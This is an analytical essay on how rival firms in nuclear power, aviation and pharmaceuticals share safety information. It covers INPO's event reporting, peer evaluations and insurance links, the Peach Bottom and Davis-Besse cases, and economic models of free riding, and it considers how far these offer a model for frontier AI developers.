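# Safety information sharing among competitors in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and its limits as a model for frontier AI

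## Why rival firms keep safety information to themselves

In safety information sharing, firms in one industry tell one another about faults, near misses, hazards and remedies, either directly or through a third party. A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but did not. If a valve sticks at one power station, the same valve may well stick at others of the same design. If the operator that finds the fault tells the others, they can replace their valves. Otherwise each has to discover the fault alone, possibly through an accident. Nuclear operators, airlines and drug companies all had reasons to withhold such information, but all came to disclose a good deal of it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice. They also face the harder question of whether rivals could learn enough from one another to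 slow down together.

### What sharing costs

Firms also withhold safety information because of exposure, the harm a firm or person suffers when a regulator, court, journalist or customer uses shared information against them. In 2006 a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after trying to take off from a runway that was too short, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs sought reports that Comair's staff had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program, through which airline workers report problems in confidence and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looks for trends. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), Comair admitted that Congress had never given such reports a legal privilege, but asked the court to read one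 into the statute, warning that the programme would otherwise "wither and die". In 2008 the judge refused, allowing the plaintiffs to have the reports under a confidentiality order and leaving airlines that disliked the result to take their case to Congress or the FAA.

Southwest Airlines, a competitor, had filed a brief supporting Comair. According to Claims Journal (2008), an insurance trade publication, Southwest's lawyers argued that staff will report far less if they expect a report to involve them in litigation. The FAA and a pilots' union also backed Comair. All of them wanted to win the case, so their predictions of collapse warrant some scepticism, and Comair itself said it would stay in the programme. But companies rarely pay lawyers to defend a rival, so Southwest evidently thought the threat was real.

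Some firms keep the findings of investigations from outsiders to limit their legal exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, describes how cyber insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and conceal forensic findings that might prove negligence. Sharing information can also carry legal risk. The US Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that companies sometimes withhold details of computer break-ins because they fear violating privacy law or antitrust law, which restricts collusion between competitors, and because they worry about their sales and share price.

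Competitive leakage is the advantage a rival gains from information shared for safety. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines it most closely, in the self-driving car industry. The study draws on 2023 interviews with twelve people at twelve organisations who worked with crash and near-crash records. All of them saw the benefit of sharing such data, but most were unwilling to make theirs public because it would reveal how their systems were designed. The events a company chooses to record reveal how it defines danger, the labels its staff attach reveal how it trains its software, and the images on which the software failed show the car's weak points. One engineer thought a competitor could work out the design of the sensors from the data, and another pointed out that much of it came from prototypes that had never reached production. Earlier research had treated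 privacy as a major obstacle, but the interviewees considered it manageable, since most of their companies already blurred faces. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through personal contacts, which probably favoured people who are more open than their colleagues, so the industry is probably more secretive than these interviews suggest.

How much proprietary information firms reveal by sharing safety information depends on how far their technologies differ. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, considered whether offshore drillers could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and exchange lessons. The commission liked the idea but saw a difficulty. Nuclear plants use a small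 number of known designs, so an inspector from another utility sees little that is new. Drilling methods vary more from company to company, and the head of the offshore regulator warned that firms might balk at inspections that exposed proprietary techniques to their competitors.

Reporting also takes more work than it may seem, and a firm that shares its reports gives away work it has paid for. Before other firms can learn from a raw log, someone has to find the event in it, work out the cause and write an account that outsiders can use. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed one person who complained that there was no easy way to search a database for the twenty situations a vehicle had handled worst. Another worked at a company with 600 to 700 people labelling data in-house.

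### What a firm gains, and why it may wait for others

The obvious gain from sharing safety information is learning from other firms in return. In nuclear power, those lessons can save a lot of money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. Place has an interest in promoting INPO membership, but if the figure is roughly right, a warning that prevents one shutdown would cover the cost of a great deal of paperwork.

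A firm also benefits, less obviously, when its competitors avoid accidents. Under a condition called common fate, one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. *Changing Business as Usual* identifies this condition in nuclear power and in aviation, where all airlines suffer if the public distrusts one of them. The damage can cross borders. Camacho notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted what many had expected to be a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power. A firm that helps a competitor avoid an accident is therefore protecting its own revenue, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends this argument to AI developers.

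Many industries lack this bond, and a company may even profit from a rival's misfortune because some of the rival's customers will switch to it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) points out that such a company has a reason to withhold any warning that would help its rival avoid harm.

Common fate does not settle the matter either, because a firm can read everyone else's reports and file none of its own. Economists call this free riding. Gordon and colleagues built a mathematical model of it with two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and what fraction of the resulting knowledge, from none to all, to pass to the other. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending and with whatever it receives from its partner. Each firm tries to minimise the sum of two things, its spending and its expected loss:

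expected cost = (chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + spending on security

If an outside body can compel sharing at no cost, both firms have lower total costs than they would without sharing. Security may get better or worse, because each firm uses the other's knowledge to spend less on it. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and its chance of a breach rises, but the saving outweighs the added risk.

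When each firm in the model chooses what fraction of its information to share, both choose zero. A firm that shares more allows its partner to spend less on security, and a partner that spends less has less information to share in return. The firms share nothing even though the model contains no lawsuits or trade secrets and assumes that neither firm wins or loses customers when the other suffers a breach.

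As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the losses its partner actually suffers, less a fixed refund. Each firm would then care about its partner's breaches as much as its own, so the contract would create a common fate. Their model is limited as a guide because its two firms make their choices only once, whereas real companies deal with each other for decades and can exclude a member that never contributes. In 2003 there was little evidence on actual sharing groups in computer security, but it suggested that their members shared very little.

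Something like free riding may be happening in nuclear power now. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but dozens of new companies want to build reactors of novel design. In April 2026, Camacho found that of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. The others benefit from the public confidence that the older operators maintain, whether or not they join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, however, said it was too early to commit, because INPO's methods need adapting to small reactors and the government has not yet decided how to oversee them. Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to join as early as 2026.

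### Four flows of safety information

The word "sharing" covers at least four different movements of information, and people often argue about one while thinking of another.

| Flow | How it works | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to firm | Companies tell their competitors about faults, directly or through a body they own | Nuclear power |
| Employee to neutral custodian | A pilot or mechanic reports to a body that neither competes with nor punishes those who file | Aviation |
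| Firm to regulator | A company notifies a public authority of a defined event, usually because the law requires it | All three industries, beside their main flow |
| Firm to public | A company posts information where anyone can read it | Pharmaceuticals |

Drug companies are the exception among the three industries because they share trial information through public registries. Trial registration means publicly recording a clinical trial's design before patients enrol, and results reporting means publicly posting the outcomes after it ends. A registry has no private channel for competitors, so whatever they learn from it is also available to everyone else, including doctors, patients, journalists and the lawyers of people who took the drug.

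Several reports may describe the same fault, and how frank they are depends on who can read them. An American nuclear operator has to file "licensee event reports" with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which are public. INPO also investigates significant events and sends its own reports to its members. These are franker, and in them plant staff reflect on their own and their colleagues' mistakes. INPO gave copies to the NRC on condition that it not make them public, and a consumer group sued to get them.

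In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the NRC and INPO told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that publishing INPO's reports would make them less candid. INPO added that it would stop supplying them voluntarily. The consumer group replied that the public event reports also describe human error and that nobody disputes their truthfulness. It thought plant staff had more to fear from their employers than from newspapers. INPO's procedure did not hide sources from their employers, although INPO stated under oath that its reports never led to discipline. The judge conceded that no testimony could establish in advance whether candour would suffer. He ruled for the NRC because both bodies were convinced that it would, and because their cooperation would suffer if he ruled otherwise. After further appeals, the appeals court decided in August 1992 that the government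 may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not customarily release, according to ELR's summary of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, between voluntary exchange, which runs in several directions and depends on trust, and incident reporting, which runs one way to an authority after a defined event. It warns that companies will share less with a group if joining it can trigger a duty to report. The forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in keeping such duties narrow. In the nuclear case, though, the regulator made much the same argument.

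### When a firm shares

The costs and gains combine into a simple rule. A firm shares a piece of safety information if

value of what it gains > exposure + leakage + labour

Some invented numbers illustrate the firm's decision. Suppose an accident at a competitor's plant would cost the firm $1 billion in lost business, and sharing a report on a fault would cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points. Sharing the report is then worth 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, to the firm. Suppose also that the report has a 5% chance of reaching a court or a newspaper, which would cost the firm $40 million. The expected cost is 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million. This exceeds the benefit even before the firm counts the costs of leakage and labour, so it stays silent.

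If a confidentiality agreement or a change in the law cuts the chance of disclosure to 1%, the exposure drops to $0.4 million. The firm then shares if leakage and labour cost less than the remaining $0.6 million, even though the fault is no more dangerous than before and the managers are no more public-spirited.

A promise to keep safety reports from courts and newspapers does not protect trade secrets from competitors, who are the reports' intended readers. De-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who filed a report or which firm it concerns, helps a little, but competitors can still see a clever design when the company's name is removed. Better secrecy law therefore cannot fix this problem for an industry whose safety reports are full of trade secrets.

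The firm in the example also counts only its own share of the benefit. If ten firms each stood to lose $1 billion from the accident, the report would be worth $10 million to the industry, five times the original exposure of $2 million. The firm would still withhold the report, because its own share would be only $1 million. It would count lessons from other firms as a benefit of reporting only if it would lose access to them by not reporting. A firm that receives everyone's reports regardless gains nothing extra by filing one, so it can again free ride. This is why penalties for not reporting matter as much as protection for firms that report.

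Nobody in a real company knows these probabilities, and the person who decides whether to report is often a pilot or control-room operator who could lose their job over it. Even so, the rule is a guide to what to ask about any industry that claims to share safety information: what firms disclosed and to whom, what prompted the sharing, what happened to those who stayed silent, and whether anyone acted on the reports. The last question matters because a report lowers the chance of an accident only if someone acts on it.

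## How American nuclear operators came to exchange reports of faults and near misses

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve was meant to open only briefly, to let off excess pressure. Because it stayed open, steam kept escaping, and the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam from this boiling pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge there showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. The operators trusted the gauge and shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged.

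Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw the same misleading water level and also cut back the emergency water. A control panel light had gone out when the valve received its signal to close, and they took this to mean it had closed. This reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

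### Who knew about the valve

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse event. After the Three Mile Island accident, a commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, traced what had become of their findings. In February 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake in a reactor at full power could well uncover the core and damage the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when it was safe to turn off the emergency pumps. Staff in another department worried that his instructions might fill the cooling system completely with water and strain it. The company had still not settled the question when Three Mile Island's valve stuck 13 months after the memo.

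The regulator, the NRC, also failed to warn the utilities, although one of its officials had pointed out in January 1978 that operators could misread the water level in this way. The Kemeny Commission found that the agency collected an enormous number of reports from plants but had no systematic way of searching them for signs of danger. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the NRC for this in 1978.

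The operators at Three Mile Island went without a warning that at least two organisations could have given them. Nobody had the job of turning one plant's mistake into an instruction for all the others, and the warning was held up by an internal disagreement at the maker and stayed in the files at the NRC. Secrecy seems to have had little to do with it, since the NRC knew of the event and the maker's engineers argued about it in writing.

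In its October 1979 report, the commission blamed people and organisations more than machinery. It concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if the operators had not interfered with it. But the operators had worked with poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and the commission did not put most of the blame on them. It also thought that both the industry and the NRC had come to treat compliance with regulations as the same thing as safety.

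The commission recommended that someone gather and analyse operating experience, the industry's term for lessons from events at working plants, and quickly send the results to every plant that might need them. It also recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

### An institute that the utilities own

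Utility leaders announced plans for INPO before the commission had finished its work, and the commission's report mentioned the new institute as a body that could be responsible for the industry's standards. INPO opened before the end of 1979. The executives had reason to move quickly, since Congress and the NRC were bound to act if they did not. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes their support to a less defensive motive, the industry's sense of common fate.

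INPO had 27 members in 2007. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), in a part that INPO wrote about itself, gives the number as 22. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant has kept up its membership since the start, so the number fell because fewer companies now operate plants.

INPO's members provide nearly all of its funding, and each company's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. The operating budget is about $110 million a year, up from $81.6 million in 2007, which is modest by the industry's standards. INPO estimates that an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million and that a typical plant in the early 1980s had six automatic shutdowns a year. At that rate, shutdowns at two plants would cost about $120 million a year, more than INPO's entire budget. By 2007 most plants had none. INPO was not the only cause of the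 decline, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and the utilities improved their equipment and training. But INPO would need to have caused only a small part of the decline to be worth its dues.

INPO's members, the companies whose mistakes it studies, also govern it. Chief executives of the utilities sit on the board, which approves the dues and elects INPO's president. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, advises the board but does not control it. The executives who can order a plant to send in its reports therefore have colleagues on the board that asks for them, and some sit on it themselves.

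Much of INPO's staff also comes from the plants. It has about 305 permanent employees and, with people on loan, about 375. Borrowed staff make up around a third of its technical workforce and usually stay for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, mostly to visit one another's plants. Both groups take what they learn back to their own plants. An engineer who has spent two years reading about other companies' failures, for example, returns with a good idea of which ones could happen there.

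### One report, from plant to plant

INPO ran the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) to draw lessons from events at one plant and pass them on to others, which nobody had done for Davis-Besse. When a plant reported an event, INPO's analysts judged how serious it was and whether it could happen elsewhere, and looked into the causes. If the lesson applied to other plants, they sent a report to the whole industry.

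An event at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina shows the first steps. In June 1989, poor drainage between a transformer and the turbine building let water cause a ground fault, an electrical leak to earth. While trying to confirm and clear the fault, the maintenance crew wrongly connected a jumper cable across another transformer, and two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power. Running without them can make this type of reactor unstable, so the operators shut it down, as the NRC requires.

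GAO lists a lack of preventive maintenance and inadequate training as causes of the wet transformer incident. Either problem could exist at any plant in the country. On 27 September 1989, about three months after the event, INPO sent the industry a Significant Event Report whose title attributed the loss of power to poor maintenance. In December, NRC staff decided that the industry needed a warning and began to draft one. They then learned that INPO had already sent its report and was planning another on similar power losses at three plants, so they dropped their draft.

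The three-plant study did more than pass on a single warning, and so did a second case in the same audit. In February 1990 INPO alerted its members to trouble with a type of low-pressure relief valve, including wrongly set nozzles that could make the valve leak or release too much water. NRC staff had been preparing a notice about the same settings, based on problems at three plants over several years. A maintenance manager at any one of these plants might reasonably have blamed an isolated mistake by a technician, while someone who saw all three cases could suspect the instructions or the valve.

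Neither case shows what the other plants did with the warning. How much they had to do depended on the type of report. According to INPO's 2007 account, SEE-IN had three main types. Significant Operating Experience Reports ranked highest, and every member had to evaluate and act on their recommendations. Significant Event Reports, the type INPO issued after Brunswick, ranked second, and Significant Event Notifications ranked third. Members were expected to review these two types and act where appropriate, which left much more to their judgment.

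INPO teams also visited each plant about every two years to check whether its response to the top-ranked recommendations had worked. On one visit, a team reviewing the recommendations on transformers found a fault that would probably have destroyed the plant's transformer if nobody had corrected it soon. The plant had already received the advice, so without the visit INPO might have counted it as successfully warned.

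Lower-ranking information could be useful without any such check. One plant found scratches on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power when the outside supply fails. The damage could have disabled the generator. Other plants read the report and inspected their own generators before any had failed. Many plants use similar components, so they had little reason to dispute that the lesson applied to them.

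By 2007 American plants were filing more than 2,000 reports a year, about 30 to 40 from each station, typically less than 50 days after the event. Each station could read more than fifty times as many reports as it wrote, too many to treat each one as urgent. The Three Mile Island operators could have missed the Davis-Besse lesson as easily among 2,000 reports as in a regulator's files. INPO's screening therefore became as important as the exchange itself.

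### The four levels in use now

INPO has since replaced the three older kinds of report with a single series called INPO Event Reports. The NRC's 2026 report describes the four levels in this series.

| Level | What it covers | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant events, a critically important issue or a worsening trend | Evaluate and carry out its recommendations |
| 2 | An area of concern that applies broadly and matters for safety or reliability, even if no significant event has occurred | Evaluate and carry out its recommendations |
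| 3 | Important events and their lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Notable trends in equipment failures, human performance or other industry-wide problems | Review it and act where appropriate |

Recommendations in Level 1 and 2 reports become industry standards, and INPO checks during plant visits whether each station has responded effectively. Level 3 and 4 reports contain no recommendations and serve only to inform. INPO can require stations to act before a serious event has taken place.

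Work on damaged fuel shows how a topic can move up to a more demanding kind of report. In 2017 and 2018 INPO sent teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from the industry to plants where fuel rods had recently failed. The teams recorded the causes and what each plant was doing about them. In mid-2018 INPO circulated a report on the trend. In 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a new standard for preventing failures caused by debris, and even plants that had never had a damaged rod had to comply.

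Plants report on three timetables. For a prompt report, a plant has to share a tentative record within six INPO business days of discovering the event or condition. An early report is due within 30 days of discovery, or within ten days of the end of the month of discovery. A normal report has to be complete within 90 days. Prompt and early reports let other plants learn of a problem before it has been fully explained, but the first explanation may turn out to be wrong.

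Under even the slowest of these deadlines, other operators would have received an account of the Davis-Besse event by late December 1977, 15 months before the Three Mile Island accident. The account alone might not have saved the reactor, because its operators needed an instruction about the emergency pumps and the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox were still arguing about what it should say. A modern Level 1 report would have forced somebody to settle the argument, because INPO must write a recommendation before it can require plants to carry it out.

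Reports from many plants also reveal problems that no single plant can fix. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO analysed them together and traced the equipment failures to four systems, including the main transformers and the pumps and pipes that feed water to make steam. Head offices and equipment suppliers, as well as the plants, had to help fix the problems. INPO concedes that progress is uneven. The industry wants to halve consequential events from their 2021 level, a goal INPO describes as "proving to be challenging".

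### Why sharing cost the utilities so little

INPO's founders barely competed with one another, an advantage few other industries have. In 1979 an American electric utility usually had a monopoly in its own territory, and state regulators set its prices to cover its reasonable costs and give its investors a return. Households in Pennsylvania could not switch to an Ohio utility whose reactor ran better, so the company that owned Davis-Besse would have lost no customers by teaching Three Mile Island's operators how to deal with a stuck valve.

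Operators revealed almost no competitive secrets by sharing reports, because they had bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers. Preparing the reports also cost a utility little, since it could generally recover the expense, along with its INPO dues, through the prices it charged. Sharing could still expose operators to lawsuits and bad publicity, so INPO kept its reports confidential.

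Reactor manufacturers had more to lose than operators from sharing warnings. Babcock & Wilcox competed with other manufacturers, and warning customers about a weakness in its own plants could have helped its rivals. Whether or not this delayed the 1978 memo, it was a reason not to depend on manufacturers for an exchange of reports. INPO gave operators a way to warn one another directly.

Federal law opened wholesale electricity to more competition in 1992, and in 1996 federal regulators ordered the owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power. Several states then allowed customers to choose their supplier. Some reactor owners began selling electricity at market prices, in competition with other companies represented on INPO's board.

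This gave operators a reason to keep some information private. When a large reactor stops unexpectedly, the market price can rise, so other generators can earn more and a trader who learns of the shutdown early can profit. A company might also hesitate to explain how it made repairs quicker or cheaper if a competitor could use the method to undercut it.

But competition also made warnings more valuable. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour loses 1,000 × 24 × $50, or $1.2 million, in sales for each day it is out of service. Under the old system, regulators might have let the utility pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers. An owner selling into a market bears more of the loss itself, so it has more reason to read about transformer failures at other plants, though not necessarily more reason to report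 its own.

INPO responded by separating safety information from commercial information. Its members agree to use what they learn to improve their plants and not to gain a commercial advantage. In 2007 INPO listed "appropriate cost and power marketing data" among the information members could withhold, and power market data are still on the list in the 2026 report. The two kinds of information are harder to separate in practice, because news of a cracked component is both a safety lesson and a clue about when the reactor will be selling power again.

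The exchange seems to have survived the opening of the markets. About a decade later, in 2007, INPO counted 2,000 or more entries a year, and no operator had left. Both facts come from INPO, which had every reason to present the system as healthy, and plants could have become less frank without submitting fewer entries. Still, companies that feared helping their competitors would probably have sent in less. The companies could also have used their seats on the board to shrink the programme, but they have approved a larger budget instead.

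Sharing was probably easier because electricity is the same whichever reactor produces it, and a utility does not win customers by maintaining its relief valves better. A nuclear operator that describes a failed pump reveals much less than a self-driving car company that shares its crash data, especially to a competitor that bought the same pump.

INPO aims to pass its event reports to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, its international counterpart. According to the NRC's 2026 report, INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have recently reduced what it can send. Competition between utilities did not cause this cutback.

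## How the nuclear industry enforces its own standards, and where that failed

INPO can tell a utility to repair its transformers, but if the utility does nothing, INPO cannot fine it or close the plant. GAO noted in 1991 that only the NRC, not INPO, had legal authority over the utilities. INPO relies instead on grading each plant and giving the grade to people whose opinion matters to the plant's owner.

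### A grade from 1 to 5

INPO arranges a visit to each plant about every two years. It describes two alternating kinds of visit in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. In a peer review, INPO staff and employees of other operators inspect everything from maintenance to fire protection. These teams have usually had 18 to 25 members. Two years later a smaller team returns, with as few as four people if the plant has been doing well. The visitors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the NRC's.

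INPO scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the score at an exit meeting. INPO's team can also share impressions, which INPO calls "often intuitive", about problems that have not yet hurt the plant's performance. A regulator would find this hard, because a company can challenge a regulator's findings and demand the evidence.

Chief executives also see one another's evaluation scores, which INPO's president has traditionally shown them behind closed doors at an annual conference. The details of each evaluation stay private.

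If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board, which is made up of fellow chief executives. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO can also apply pressure through training. An independent board that it supports accredits the courses for plant staff and can put them on probation or withdraw approval. The NRC accepts the accrediting board's standards as meeting its own training rule, so a plant that loses accreditation could also get into trouble with the regulator.

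Two years is a long time for a plant to deteriorate unnoticed, so since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants between visits. Each monitoring leader follows about six stations, reviews their data and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO places every station in one of three categories:

| Category | Condition of the plant | What INPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Performs very well and corrects its own weaknesses | Routine contact |
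| Augmented monitoring | Performs well but has gaps | Requires a detailed improvement plan and may send help |
| Full monitoring | Has wider or deeper gaps and generally cannot recover alone | Draws up a recovery plan with help from INPO and other companies |

INPO describes plants in the lowest category as posing a higher risk "to the industry", which implies that a failure at one plant would harm the others. It adopted these categories in 2021, partly to reduce the burden on strong performers. This puts its staff where they are most needed, but fewer outsiders visit plants with good reputations.

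### What the insurers do with the grades

INPO's members have told it to send their evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the firms it insures, which share its losses. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the ratings agency AM Best found that NEIL covers essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities. NEIL also pays part of the cost of replacement electricity when an insured plant is out of service. Each member therefore helps pay for the others' accidents and has a financial reason to want INPO's inspectors to be strict with the other members.

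NEIL reads the reports for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and INPO says its evaluations affect members' insurance rates. But INPO does not say how much more a plant scoring 3 pays than one scoring 1, so it is hard to know whether the difference is large enough to influence managers' decisions. The threat of losing cover is probably a stronger incentive. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of property insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a plant after an accident, and an owner that NEIL turned away would have few other insurers to choose from.

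A separate pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. It inspects plants itself and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI systems, reports that these surcharges correlate with an INPO safety index and with the NRC's reports. In 1991 NEIL was the only insurer that received INPO's evaluations. If American Nuclear Insurers still didn't receive them when it set the surcharges, the correlation suggests that INPO's index reflects real differences in risk, although the insurer's inspectors may just have relied on the NRC's public findings.

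### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's methods was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records that an INPO study in December 1985 found the company's performance still declining. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, Lee Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

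The NRC also issued a warning in June 1986, when it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators, which it saw as part of a pattern of inattention and complacency. Its senior staff official made the same point in a letter to Everett. Both the industry's inspectors and the government's had warned the chairman within about six months, but neither warning was enough.

In March 1987 the NRC heard that control room operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant were sleeping on duty. On 31 March, after investigators confirmed the information, it ordered the company to shut down the plant's reactors (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The NRC chairman, Lando Zech, later said the order was given because inattentiveness among the operators was pervasive and management had failed to correct it.

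In Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, Everett told employees that the plan's main themes were plant leadership and the station's culture. INPO thought the problems extended to levels of the company above the plant. On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the company a letter that reviewed the history of INPO's evaluations and made recommendations, and INPO pressed its case with the board. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

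On 29 January the company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). According to TMIA (2019), he resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism had become public. Everett also left that year. In April 1989 the NRC voted to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the closure at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

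INPO had identified the decline at least 15 months before the order, but its private letter to the chairman did not stop it. Its later letter probably helped remove the company's leaders, which the NRC's order had not done in nine months. But by then the company was losing money every day the reactors stood idle and needed the NRC's permission to restart them, so the directors had a much stronger reason to listen to Pate than Everett did in January 1986. INPO's criticism had also reached the public, which its normal procedures are designed to prevent.

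### Did the peers or the regulator do the work?

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, describes the industry's self-regulation as surprisingly successful. The title refers to the utilities' common fate, which gives each of them a reason to put pressure on the worst performers. Rees calls this system "communitarian regulation", and it relies more on shared professional standards and the disapproval of colleagues than on penalties.

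The industry became safer. INPO's chairman, James Rhodes, told a Senate hearing in July 1998 that significant events had fallen from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999). The count came from NRC data, so INPO could not have produced the trend by grading its members generously. But the NRC was inspecting the same reactors throughout, so the figures cannot separate its influence from INPO's.

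There is better evidence that INPO notices some problems before the NRC does. At a conference in March 2026, recorded in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the agency's top staff official, Michael King, said INPO had at times spotted a decline before the NRC could, at plants that had met every federal requirement. King was sharing a stage with INPO's president and had reason to be polite, but his statement still carries some weight because regulators do not often volunteer this.

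Critics of Rees's argument can point to the much greater cost of trouble with the NRC. In the 1990s the agency kept a public "watch list" of problem plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the senators that companies spent an average of $200 million per reactor after the NRC listed their plants, and that their share prices and bond ratings usually fell. The association wanted the list abolished, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But even a quarter of that would hurt a company far more than an embarrassing hour at a conference. Investors also never see INPO scores, so they cannot react to them.

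The NRC used this power late. Gary Jones of GAO told the same hearing that the agency had meant the list as an early warning but tended to wait for a significant event before adding a plant. Senator Joseph Lieberman said that four Connecticut plants with a reputation as some of the best run in the country had all ended up closed and on the list. The only early warning he recalled had come from whistleblowers. INPO had also been evaluating those plants, and whatever it told their owners in private did not prevent the closures.

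Rees did not think that peer pressure could work alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a later article by him and Neil Gunningham for the view that private regulation is more effective under a standing threat of government action. Peach Bottom fits that view better than it fits an explanation based on peer pressure alone, because INPO could diagnose a problem that broke no rule and the NRC could make ignoring the diagnosis expensive.

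INPO can keep raising its standards, which a regulator probably should not do. Joe Colvin, who ran the Nuclear Energy Institute, complained to the senators that NRC inspectors kept raising their expectations, so companies never knew what the law required. He did not object to INPO doing the same, because the utilities set those standards themselves. Companies have accepted rising voluntary standards for decades although they would fight a rising legal minimum, perhaps because failing to meet a voluntary standard does not break the law.

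### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse, where a valve had stuck open in 1977, came close to a much worse accident 25 years later. The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Tubes for the control rods pass through the reactor's steel lid. Some of these tubes had cracked, and water leaked onto the lid, where it boiled away and left the acid behind. In March 2002, workers repairing a tube found that the acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through more than six inches of steel.

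Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the top of the reactor. The NRC later estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of a core melt over the preceding year, which is very high for a single reactor.

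Staff at Davis-Besse had several warnings of the corrosion. The NRC had written to operators in 1988 about boric acid corroding steel. The plant's staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during successive refuelling shutdowns and had not removed all of them. Rust was clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the building, so workers had to change them every day or two. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid so that people could inspect and clean it properly, but managers put the work off for about a decade.

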